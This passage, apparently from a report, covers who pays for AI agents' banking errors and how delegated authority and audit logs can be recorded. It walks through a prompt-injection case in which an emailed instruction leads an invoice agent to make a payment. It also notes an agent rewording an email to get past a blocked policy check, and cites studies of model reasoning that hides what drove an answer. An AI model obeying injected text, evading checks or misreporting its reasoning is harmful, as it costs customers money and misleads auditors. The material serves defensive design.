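The banks have a reasonable case, because the customer picks the agent, gives it instructions and can turn it off, while the bank sees only a valid login. If banks had to refund every loss caused by an agent misreading its instructions, they would be insuring products they can't test, and customers would have less reason to choose a careful agent. According to Albu, JPMorgan also worries about thousands of "rogue agents".

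Consumers can reply that they can't test an agent any better than the bank can. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, observes in Colliander's article that consumers approve goals, not every click. A bank can spot an unusual payment whether the customer or an agent submits it, and liability gives the bank a reason to look. Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*, a petition to five large banks, asks them to require explicit approval before an agent moves money, let customers withdraw access immediately and investigate losses promptly. Bank of America also wants human approval, so the two sides disagree less about how to prevent losses than about who should pay for them.

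Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move that money to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. That is an upper bound, since people keep some of this cash to pay bills. But the potential loss is large enough to justify some skepticism about the banks' safety arguments, particularly while they build agents of their own.

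The best division would probably leave losses from an agent's ordinary misreadings with the customer and the agent's provider, and make the bank refund theft whether the criminal tricked a person or a program. That would require a change in the law or a court willing to interpret the current law generously. The bank would also need better evidence of what the customer had approved.

### Signed payment mandates

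A correct password shows only that somebody had the password. A signed payment mandate records what the customer agreed to buy or pay. The customer's device signs the mandate with a secret key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the mandate since.

The version of its Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025 uses three such records. If the customer is present, the shop and then the customer sign a cart mandate, which lists the goods and the price. If the customer will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, such as "running shoes, size 42, under $120, by Friday", and the agent may buy anything that fits. A payment mandate then shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

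The card networks' schemes focus more on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The customer or bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card.

A cart mandate would help with the builder's invoice, because the customer would see $2,400 before signing. An intent mandate that just said "pay the builder's invoice" would keep the ambiguity that caused the mistake. A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. A fake shop offering the right shoes for $95 would satisfy every condition in the mandate, and all the signatures would be genuine. Withdrawing a mandate protects the customer only if the shop or the bank checks for withdrawals before taking the money, so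 an early expiry date may be the better safeguard.

These schemes are mainly for purchases, and do little about an agent that logs in to a bank's website with a saved password. They also don't determine who bears the loss. A customer could use a signed limit of $120 to show that they hadn't approved a payment of $1,200, but under the American exception the customer still bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bank could use the same signature to prove that the customer had authorised the agent.

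## How one agent passes authority to another

A signed mandate records what one customer allowed one agent to do. When agents pass parts of a task on, each agent must show the next system that it may act, and for whom. The credential it carries determines how well it can show this.

### Borrowed logins and shared keys

Suppose that, in the loan example, a loan officer gives the intake agent her username and password. The agent opens an applicant's file, and the bank's log shows that she opened it. If the agent then sends the file to the wrong company, the log still has only her name, and she may struggle to prove that she didn't do it.

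Giving agents personal and work logins has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST singles out financial transactions and health records, where a firm must be able to prove who did something so that the person can't later deny it. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop causes the same problem, because it can do whatever the employee can.

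Developers often give an agent an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and it usually gives access to a whole service. People also leave keys in settings files and logs, where other programs can read them.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies advise firms to give every agent its own identity with narrow permissions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The log can then show which agent opened a file, but separate identities alone don't show who allowed the agent to open it.

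### Access tokens and the "act" field

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the buttons that let an app see someone's calendar without learning their password. The app receives an access token from an authorization server, a service that checks identities and decides what to allow. Many tokens are short pieces of signed data with named fields:

- `iss`, the server that issued the token
- `sub`, the subject, whose authority the token carries
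- `aud`, the audience, meaning the system that should accept it
- `scope`, the permitted actions
- `exp`, the time when it stops working

The receiving system checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time, then allows only what the scope covers. An agent can't widen its own scope, because any edit would invalidate the signature.

An agent that receives a token often needs a different one to call the next system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how it gets one. The standard comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The agent sends the authorization server a token for the party it acts for, called the subject, and optionally another that identifies the agent itself. The server checks them and decides whether to issue a new token. A field called `may_act` can specify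 in advance who may act for the subject.

The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the subject, so the receiver can't tell the agent from its principal, as with a borrowed login, though the token has tighter limits. A delegation token also identifies the subject, but adds an `act` field that names the party acting for it. If that party delegates again, the server puts the new actor in the outer `act` field and nests the earlier one inside.

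In the loan example, the bank's lending department is the subject. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the payslip to a document reader that another company runs. Its token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://reader.example",
  "sub": "lending@bank.example",
  "scope": "payslip:read",
  "application": "4417",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "income-agent@supplier.example",
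    "act": { "sub": "intake-agent@bank.example" }
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent is acting for the lending department, and the intake agent acted before it. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The bank added the `application` field itself, and without it the token would cover any payslip.

The same department and application number appear in every token for this loan. The other fields change as follows:

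| Step | Audience | Actors, latest first | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank starts the task | Authorization server | Intake agent | All five permissions below |
| The intake agent asks for the applicant's income | Supplier's agent | Intake agent | `income:verify`, `payslip:read` |
| The supplier's agent sends on the payslip | Document reader | Supplier's agent, intake agent | `payslip:read` |
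| The intake agent asks for a credit decision | Credit agent | Intake agent | `credit:assess`, `decision:write` |
| The credit agent records the refusal | Loan system | Credit agent, intake agent | `decision:write` |
| The intake agent asks for a letter | Letter agent | Intake agent | `letter:send` |
| The letter agent sends it | Mail system | Letter agent, intake agent | `letter:send` |

The intake agent has to hold `decision:write` to pass it on, although it should not record decisions itself. The loan system can prevent it from doing so by accepting decisions only when the credit agent is the current actor. It can't check earlier actors in the same way, because the standard forbids the receiver to consider them when deciding on access.

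The token that records the refusal doesn't include the supplier because the supplier's agent isn't part of that delegation chain. It returned a figure to the intake agent but never delegated anything to the credit agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends keeping separate maps of who gave authority to whom and where information came from. Here, only the information map would show the wrong income.

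### Authority can only shrink

An agent shouldn't be able to give away more authority than it has. Its permission should therefore be the intersection of all the grants above it, meaning only those actions that every grant allows. If the grants are G₁, G₂ and so on up to Gₙ, the last agent's permission is:

P = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

For a spending limit, the intersection is simply the smallest limit. In the claim for the dented door, an insurer might make these grants:

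| Grant | Limit per payment | Types of claim | Resulting permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager to orchestrator | 5,000 | Motor, home | 5,000 on motor or home claims |
| Orchestrator to repair agent | 2,000 | Motor | 2,000 on motor claims |
| Repair agent to payment agent | 3,000 | Motor, travel | 2,000 on motor claims |

The repair agent tried to give the payment agent a limit of 3,000 and permission for travel claims. The payment agent receives neither, because the repair agent did not have them itself.

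This rule caps each payment but not the total. If the orchestrator uses three repair agents, each could approve 2,000 on the same claim, for a total of 6,000. An insurer that wants to cap the whole claim at 5,000 needs a shared budget that every payment reduces, and a token can't track that budget by itself.

Token exchange doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks either. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but they leave the policy to whoever runs the authorization server. A badly configured server could exchange a token that only allows an agent to read a payslip for one that allows it to change a decision.

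Macaroons, a token design from 2014, use cryptography to stop an agent from removing restrictions on the authority it receives. The server uses a secret key k to compute a code for the original token, s₀ = H(k, token), where H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. To add a restriction such as "motor claims only", the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, restriction) and passes on s₁ but not s₀. The next agent can add more restrictions, but it can't remove this one without s₀. But checking the result normally requires k, so the design is easier to use inside one firm than between a bank and its suppliers.

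A harder problem is describing the right permission. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents or when the task ends. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add details such as an amount and a recipient. That works for a payment of 1,200 to a particular garage, but not for an instruction to look into anything suspicious. Some researchers use software to derive precise permissions from the instruction, but an ambiguous instruction can produce the wrong permissions, and a manipulated prompt can produce ones that are too broad.

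### Expiry and revocation

A short lifetime limits the damage a stolen or forgotten token can do. In the standard's examples, tokens last for a minute or an hour. But the expiry time isn't tied to the task, so a token may still be valid after the loan decision is finished, or expire halfway through.

Exchanging tokens can also extend authority past the original token's expiry. Suppose every new token lasts 30 minutes and the intake agent's token for calling the supplier expires at 10:30. At 10:29 the supplier's agent exchanges it for one that lasts until 10:59, and at 10:58 the document reader exchanges that for one that lasts until 11:28. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it was exchanged for, but the standard doesn't require this.

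Revocation has a similar gap. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the bank revokes the intake agent's token, the supplier's token may keep working. The server could revoke every token derived from the original if it kept a record of them. Receivers could also check with the server that a token is still valid each time an agent presents it. This is safer for payments, but it adds a delay and stops work whenever the server is down.

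Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke authority besides theft, including a finished task, a new model or prompt, and unusual behaviour. Permissions can also grow without anyone changing the agent's code. If a firm approves an agent to read calendars and later connects a payment tool, the agent can make payments, which nobody considered when approving it. The review recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool. It also keeps "suspended" and "retired" as states in an agent's record, so that switching an agent off doesn't erase the evidence of what it was.

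Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A proof-of-possession token works only with a secret key that the agent keeps, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens, and are for US federal agencies and cloud providers. A private bank could still put the same requirements in a supplier's contract.

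### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. A program with wide permissions uses them on behalf of a party that lacks them, because it doesn't distinguish its own authority from the requester's.

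Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues trace how it could happen with invoices:

1. An employee asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One email contains an instruction to make a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent, but not the restriction that the task is read-only.
4. The sub-agent calls the payment system with a valid credential.
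5. The payment system recognises the caller and pays.

Every login in this sequence is genuine. The payment system cannot detect that the instruction came from an email rather than the employee.

Shrinking authority stops this attack only if the finance sub-agent has to use the permission it received with the request. That permission is a read-only token, so the payment system would reject the payment. If the sub-agent also has a standing permission to make payments, it can use that instead, and the limits on the orchestrator won't prevent the payment. Firms like standing permissions because they are quick to set up, so this is probably the first weakness to look for.

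A stricter design, the object-capability approach, gives components no standing permissions. Each component can use only the specific permissions it is given, such as access to a single invoice. This removes the cause of the confusion, but Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces the approach from end to end.

Even that would not stop an attack that uses only actions the task allows. If the employee also lets the agent email its summary to colleagues, a hidden instruction could make the agent add a false bank account number to the summary, and no permission check would block it.

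### What MCP and A2A carry from step to step

Two protocols are now common for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents send each other tasks. MCP has spread quickly. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

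MCP uses OAuth to control access. An agent presents a token to a tool's server, and under the rules MCP adopted in June 2025, the server may not forward that token to another service and must obtain a separate one. Restricting each token to one service is a sensible defence against confused deputies, but the new token doesn't have to identify the person who started the task or the agents that handled it earlier. MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information, which a malicious server could use to request a password. NIST notes the protocol's warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

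Under A2A, an agent publishes a card with its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. The calling agent sends its credentials alongside the task, and the two agents can use a task ID to link their messages. The next agent in the chain gets a new connection with its own credentials.

So neither protocol carries a complete delegation chain unless a firm adds one. The bank could put nested `act` fields in the tokens it uses with either protocol, but the supplier would have to preserve them when it calls the document reader, and the document reader would have to trust the bank's authorization server. Surapani and colleagues describe an Agent Identity Protocol that would work with both protocols and attach a permission that narrows at each step, along with evidence of where it came from. They call it an early proposal that depends on tool providers adopting it.

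### Proposals and standards in progress

In 2025, South and colleagues published an influential proposal for "authenticated delegation", which builds on OAuth and its companion for logging people in, OpenID Connect. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the aim as delegation that is authenticated, authorised and auditable. A service could check that an agent acts for a real person without treating the agent as that person.

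The proposal also has software translate ordinary instructions into access rules that a person can review. This is better than letting the agent interpret its own limits, but it relies on a reviewer who understands the rules and has time to read them. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", where people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a longer white paper by South, also covers agents that delegate to agents of their own.

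The IETF has published a standard for token exchange, but it still lacks rules for longer chains. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that firms have to invent their own conventions for extending a chain, checking it and deciding how much of it to reveal. Their draft, which has one co-author from JPMorgan Chase, proposes two kinds of chain. In a "declared" chain, everyone trusts the authorization server's record of who acted. In a "verified" chain, each actor also signs its own step, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the server alone. Either kind can reveal all the actors, some of them or only the current one. That choice matters to a bank that wants proof of its supplier's part without showing the supplier how its lending department works.

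*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic inconsistency. Systems use different fields to identify the software, its principal and the actor, so a token that is clear to one firm may be unclear to another. The draft gives each a fixed place. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and neither this one nor the actor-chain draft is an adopted standard. McGuinness's April version was due to lapse on 1 November unless renewed, and the June version of the actor-chain draft expires on 17 December.

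NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how an agent should prove its authority and how firms should handle delegation. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk on 10 November. NIST followed up with a post in August and another in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the demonstration project that is meant to produce a practical guide was still only planned in November.

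The first phase of that project will cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start, since a firm can control its own agents. But banks can expect little help from this phase with customers' agents, which several banks are now blocking.

### Permitted, wise and lawful

With all of this in place, the bank could prove that its credit agent had permission to refuse the loan. Whether the refusal was wise depends on facts outside the tokens, such as how often the employer pays. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues point out that the big cloud companies' access controls can establish that an agent may call a service, but not that a particular call suits the user's task. Prasad and colleagues explicitly exclude from their draft business policy and the safety of the data that agents exchange.

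An agent with valid credentials can still act unlawfully, because a bank can't authorise it to do what the bank itself may not do. If the bank's lending policy unlawfully disadvantages applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a credit agent that refuses someone under that policy has made an illegal decision, even if its credentials are in order. Besanson (2026) accepts the same limit in *SARC*, which proposes turning legal duties into checks that run while an agent works. A system can pass every check and still break the law if the checks are wrong.

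Good judgement doesn't give an agent authority either. A fraud-detection agent may correctly spot a theft in progress but lack the authority to freeze the account. The bank's systems should refuse its request and alert someone who has that authority, even if the delay costs money, because they can't reliably distinguish a correct alarm from a manipulated one.

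## What an audit trail must record about delegated work

A token can prove an agent's permission while the agent is working, but it soon expires. If the refused applicant complains in March, the bank has to rely on whatever it stored in December. An audit trail is the stored record from which an outsider, such as a supervisor or a court, can reconstruct what happened, which agent did it and under whose authority. The agents may keep no memory of the case, and the outsider has no reason to trust the bank's unsupported account, so a fact missing from the trail may be impossible to establish later.

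### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work backwards to the evidence it needs. The verdict has five parts, and each needs its own condition:

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the loan record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a call to the supplier's agent but not the figure it returned |
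| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | No field shows whether a person approved the refusal |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the document reader but not the agents that passed it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Somebody at the bank could edit an entry unnoticed |

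The record of actions is measured in two ways, by the share of actions it includes and by the share of needed facts it records about them. Both matter because a log can include every action and still be useless. Suppose a loan decision took seven actions, and an auditor needs five facts about each: the tool, what the agent sent, what came back, who called the tool and when. A log that keeps only the tool and the time for each action covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the facts.

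An audit trail needs context because the same action can be innocent or suspicious. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the wording, and a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent a routine email or got around the check.

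Responsibility here means the chain of people and software behind an action. Knowing that chain is useful to a court but doesn't settle legal liability. Integrity supports the other four conditions, since even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it. Hash chains and digital signatures can reveal such changes.

Under the paper's definition, a system is auditable if its scores pass thresholds that the firm sets. The paper gives no guidance on setting them. Averages are also more useful to a developer comparing logging tools than to a bank facing one complaint. A log that records 999 of 1,000 actions scores 99.9%, but the missing action may be the one that misread the payslip. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet fully audited a working system against all five conditions.

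### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Suppose the bank's policy requires a person to approve every refusal that relies on an income figure from outside the bank. To check this, an auditor needs to know the decision, the source of the income figure and who approved the refusal. If the log format has no field for the approver, neither the bank nor its supervisor can show whether the bank complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

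Their result is that a rule is decidable only if the log preserves every field the rule needs about the relevant steps. If even one needed field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues say this result is important in practice, though not deep. A bank can log ten million actions and still be unable to check the rule, because more entries of the same kind don't add the missing field. Without that field, the bank also can't check any other rule about approval, such as those on large loans or raised credit limits.

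The result is slightly too strict about breaches. If a rule requires both a person's approval and a credit check less than 30 days old, a log that omits the approver but shows a 90-day-old check still shows that the bank broke the rule. The bank can't prove compliance without the missing field, but a supervisor may not need it to prove a breach. Having the field somewhere in the log also isn't always enough, because an approver's name on the income check doesn't show that anybody approved the refusal.

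A bank should list its rules first and design the log to fit them. Besanson proposes that the record show, for every action, which rules applied, where the system checked them, the result of each check and how the system responded. The bank should also store the version of each rule, since its lending policy may change between a loan refusal and the customer's complaint.

An audit trail should also record when a step did not happen. A blank approval field on a refused application could mean that nobody approved the refusal or that the software failed to save the approval, so the log needs an explicit value such as "none". Even with a perfect log, an automated check covers only rules that a machine can test, such as "a person must approve this", and can't show whether the applicant was treated fairly.

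### Why ordinary logs can't show the grant of authority

Most firms already log individual actions, and many also keep traces, which link each step of a computation to the step that triggered it. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that actions in one trace can belong to different jobs, so investigators can't assume that a trace covers only one job. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software.

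Suppose an analyst gives one agent two jobs on the same morning. One is to update a report on missed repayments, and the other is to answer a colleague's question on Slack, a chat service. The log contains six events:

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read last month's report in Google Drive | A |
| 2 | Read the question in Slack | B |
| 3 | Read a list of customers in arrears in Google Drive | B |
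| 4 | Read a page in Confluence, an internal wiki | B |
| 5 | Post an answer in Slack | B |
| 6 | Write the new report in Google Drive | A |

If the investigator sorts the events by trace, the report job consists of events 1 and 6, and the Slack job has the other four. If they sort by tool, the report job consists of events 1, 3 and 6. (Mishra and Sharad's printed example has event 3 in trace A, where both methods give the same split, so this version moves it to trace B.)

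In event 3, the agent may have opened the customer list to answer the question, or it may have fetched the list for the report during a run that the Slack message triggered. If the analyst allowed it to use the list only for the report, opening the list to answer the question exceeded its authority. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from it whether this happened.

The general proof works the same way. Let E be the set of events and D the set of delegations. The log contains E, the links between events and some facts about each event. It doesn't contain the relation R ⊆ D × E, which matches events to delegations. Take two delegations, d₁ and d₂, and choose two different groups of events, S and S′, each with some but not all of the events in E. Now compare two possible histories:

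- the agent carried out S under d₁ and everything else under d₂
- the agent carried out S′ under d₁ and everything else under d₂

The log does not depend on R, so both histories produce the same log, and no analysis of it can show which is true. Six events can be split between two jobs in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each job gets at least one.

The proof assumes that no recorded fact reveals the delegation. In practice, an investigator could dismiss most of the 62 splits as absurd, and there is nothing to work out if the agent had only one job. A firm that logs the contents of its agents' tokens may also have some of the missing information. But an educated guess that is good enough for fixing software is poor evidence in a dispute with a customer.

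### A delegation identifier

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway, which sits between the agents and their tools, attaches a delegation identifier to every action. When an agent delegates part of its work, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent. The loan decision would produce this tree:

```
del-4417-1          lending department to intake agent
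    del-4417-2      intake agent to supplier's income agent
        del-4417-3  income agent to document reader
    del-4417-4      intake agent to credit agent
    del-4417-5      intake agent to letter agent
```

A search that starts at `del-4417-1` and includes everything below it returns the whole decision, however many traces it spans, while one that starts at `del-4417-2` returns only the supplier's part.

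Session numbers can't replace delegation identifiers because they don't show which delegation came from which. A sub-agent on another company's system starts its own session, and a retry may start one more. The gateway also has to issue the identifiers itself and tie them to a principal whose identity it has checked. Otherwise, a compromised agent could label its actions with the identifier of a harmless job. If an action arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound so that an investigator doesn't mistake missing authority for a missing log entry.

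Mishra and Sharad tested the alternatives on simulated work. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents ran many subtasks in parallel, and 4% when retries were frequent. In another simulation, each delegation happened to form a single connected trace, and the median was 100%. The figures therefore depend heavily on how the simulated agents behave. The identifier recovers every action that passes through the gateway, but this follows from its design, not from the experiments.

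In a small test with real tool calls, the richer entries took 247 more bytes each and added at most 0.29 milliseconds of delay for 95% of calls. At that size, a bank that logs ten million actions a day would need about 2.5 gigabytes of extra storage daily. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overheads in full-scale use, but storage and delay are unlikely to be the main obstacles to keeping richer records.

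Getting suppliers to take part is probably hard. The bank's gateway can't detect the supplier's call to the document reader, so the supplier has to record its own actions under the bank's identifier and pass that identifier on, as it would with nested `act` fields. The bank would need to require this by contract.

Like the tokens, the identifier tracks how authority is passed on, not how information is, so the tree doesn't connect the refusal to the supplier's figure. Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary traces have the same gap, because they show what each step did but not what it relied on. The log needs a separate link from each result to the information used to produce it.

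### A log entry for the misread payslip

The supplier could record this entry when its agent works out the applicant's income:

```
{
  "event_id": "ev-0093",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:52:07Z",
  "phase": "income check, attempt 1, finished",
  "delegation_id": "del-4417-2",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-4417-1",
  "principal": "lending@bank.example",
  "called_by": "intake-agent@bank.example",
  "agent": {
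    "id": "income-agent@supplier.example",
    "version": "3.8.1",
    "model": "example-model-2026-10"
  },
  "authority": {
    "scope": ["income:verify", "payslip:read"],
    "expires": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z"
  },
  "action": { "operation": "income.verify", "outcome": "success" },
  "inputs": [{ "document": "payslip-88213", "from_event": "ev-0091" }],
  "output": {
    "pay": 2000,
    "pay_period": "monthly",
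    "annual_income": 24000
  },
  "rules_checked": [{
    "rule": "payslip-under-60-days-old",
    "version": "2026-09",
    "result": "pass"
  }],
  "approval": "none",
  "trace_id": "T2",
  "recorded_by": "gateway@supplier.example"
}
```

Suppose the bank's entry for the refusal gives `ev-0093` as the source of the income figure. An auditor can go from the refusal to `ev-0093`, and from there to the payslip, which shows pay of 2,000 every two weeks. The payslip is enough to prove that the figure of 24,000 is wrong. The `pay_period` field also explains the error, but the supplier would record it only if somebody had thought about pay periods when designing the log.

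An entry like this can satisfy all five conditions even though the income is wrong. The action succeeded, the agent had permission, and the payslip passed the only rule that applied to it. The entry is useful because it lets somebody find the mistake later and search for other payslips that the same version of the agent read as monthly.

The entry refers to the payslip without copying it. It lists the token's permissions but not the token itself, because someone with access to the log might use it. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can hold personal data, credentials and reasoning in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Keeping only references reduces that risk, but a reference is useful only while the bank or the supplier still has the payslip. The law may also dictate some of the log's contents and how long a firm must keep them.

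### What OpenTelemetry and PROV capture

Firms don't have to invent all of these fields. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for traces and other technical records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for AI agents, though it still labels them as under development. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, describes where information came from. It links agents, activities and the things they use or produce, so part of the loan decision would look like this:

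```
income-figure   wasDerivedFrom    payslip-88213
income-agent    actedOnBehalfOf   intake-agent
intake-agent    actedOnBehalfOf   lending-department
```

The two standards cover different parts of the log entry:

| What the auditor needs | OpenTelemetry | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, its version and its model | Yes | The agent, with other details as optional attributes |
| The step that triggered this one | Yes | Yes |
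| The delegation behind the action | Can carry an identifier but doesn't define one | Yes, as a link between agents |
| The information the agent used | Optional | Yes |
| Permissions, rule checks and approvals | As custom fields | As custom attributes |

OpenTelemetry would help an engineer find out why the income check was slow or which model it used. By default, it leaves out the messages that agents send and receive, which protects applicants' privacy but means a standard trace might not include the figure of 24,000. PROV is better at linking that figure to the payslip. Surapani and colleagues note that following its `actedOnBehalfOf` links gives the full delegation chain, but that the record becomes very large when agents search thousands of documents. They mention the option of keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. A loan refusal is a high-risk action,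 so its record should keep full detail.

PROV also leaves some responsibility with whoever delegates a task, but it doesn't specify how much. In the standard's own example, which LinkML's *Class* page on delegation reproduces, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way.

According to Mishra and Sharad, neither standard specifies who may issue a delegation identifier or how to record that the identifier is missing. Their format can work with both, so a bank could add the missing rules without replacing its existing tools.

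### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A firm could store that text as the explanation of a decision, but the written reasoning isn't necessarily what produced the answer. It might still help with the payslip, where a line such as "2,000 a month for 12 months is 24,000" would take an auditor straight to the mistake.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. The study tested older models, and the figure may be different for current ones. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude much from what a model's reasoning leaves out. The bank should investigate if the credit agent's reasoning mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood may have affected the decision even if the reasoning never mentions it.

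Researchers can test whether an agent's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change. It still gave almost the same final answer as before, with a similarity score of 0.97, and the paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning to justify its answer after the fact. This case doesn't quite prove that, because an agent that noticed the false premise and corrected it would also return to its original answer. The paper found no sign that longer reasoning is more reliable, so a long explanation from a supplier may be no more trustworthy than a short one.

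*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more general test in which someone changes a step that should affect the answer and checks that the answer changes as expected. The supplier could replace "monthly" with "every two weeks" in its agent's reasoning and let the agent finish. If the income rises to 52,000, the written step probably affected the answer. If it stays at 24,000, the text is weak evidence of how the agent reached the figure. The supplier would need to use the same model version and repeat the test several times, since the output can vary.

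A model's later explanation is a poor substitute for the original text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that written reasoning can influence an answer without the model acknowledging it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that reasoning that helps predict a decision doesn't explain it unless there is also evidence favouring that explanation over other plausible ones. For the refused loan, the bank could rerun the application with a corrected income and then with a different neighbourhood. If only the income changes the result, that is better evidence of why the loan was refused than anything the agent wrote.

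A stricter format may still make records more complete. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose storing reasoning in structured records and blocking any lasting system change that lacks one. The loan system would then block any refusal that lacked a record. But a model can put a false reason in a compulsory field as easily as in free text.

The bank should probably keep the reasoning, clearly labelled as model-generated text. Mishra and Sharad similarly treat facts that the gateway observes as authoritative and notes from the agent as untrusted hints.

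### How much firms can trace today

The most quoted figure on current practice, repeated by Surapani and colleagues, is that only 28% of organisations can trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) announcement of the survey says "to a human or system", so the share that can trace actions to a human may be lower. However, the 28% excludes firms that can trace agents in their main systems but not everywhere.

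In the alliance's survey, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. The alliance collected 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

A survey with a different sponsor had similar results. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents run under human users' identities. The survey had 228 responses in January 2026, and its sponsor, Aembit, also sells access controls for agents. Both sponsors benefit from bad results, and neither survey singles out regulated firms.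 The answers about accounts are more convincing than the rest because they describe a specific practice rather than a respondent's confidence.

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with their own tool, which reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. The researchers treat these security weaknesses only as an indirect sign of poor auditability, reasoning that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

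That inference is reasonable, but the number is weak evidence about banks. Several of the projects are research software, and only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 initial findings as likely false alarms.

The paper's evidence on feasibility is more useful. Another tool from the same group checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record of what the agent sent, what came back and which policy decision applied, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But the record identifies only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full delegation chain behind the call.

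## Keeping the audit trail accurate and unaltered

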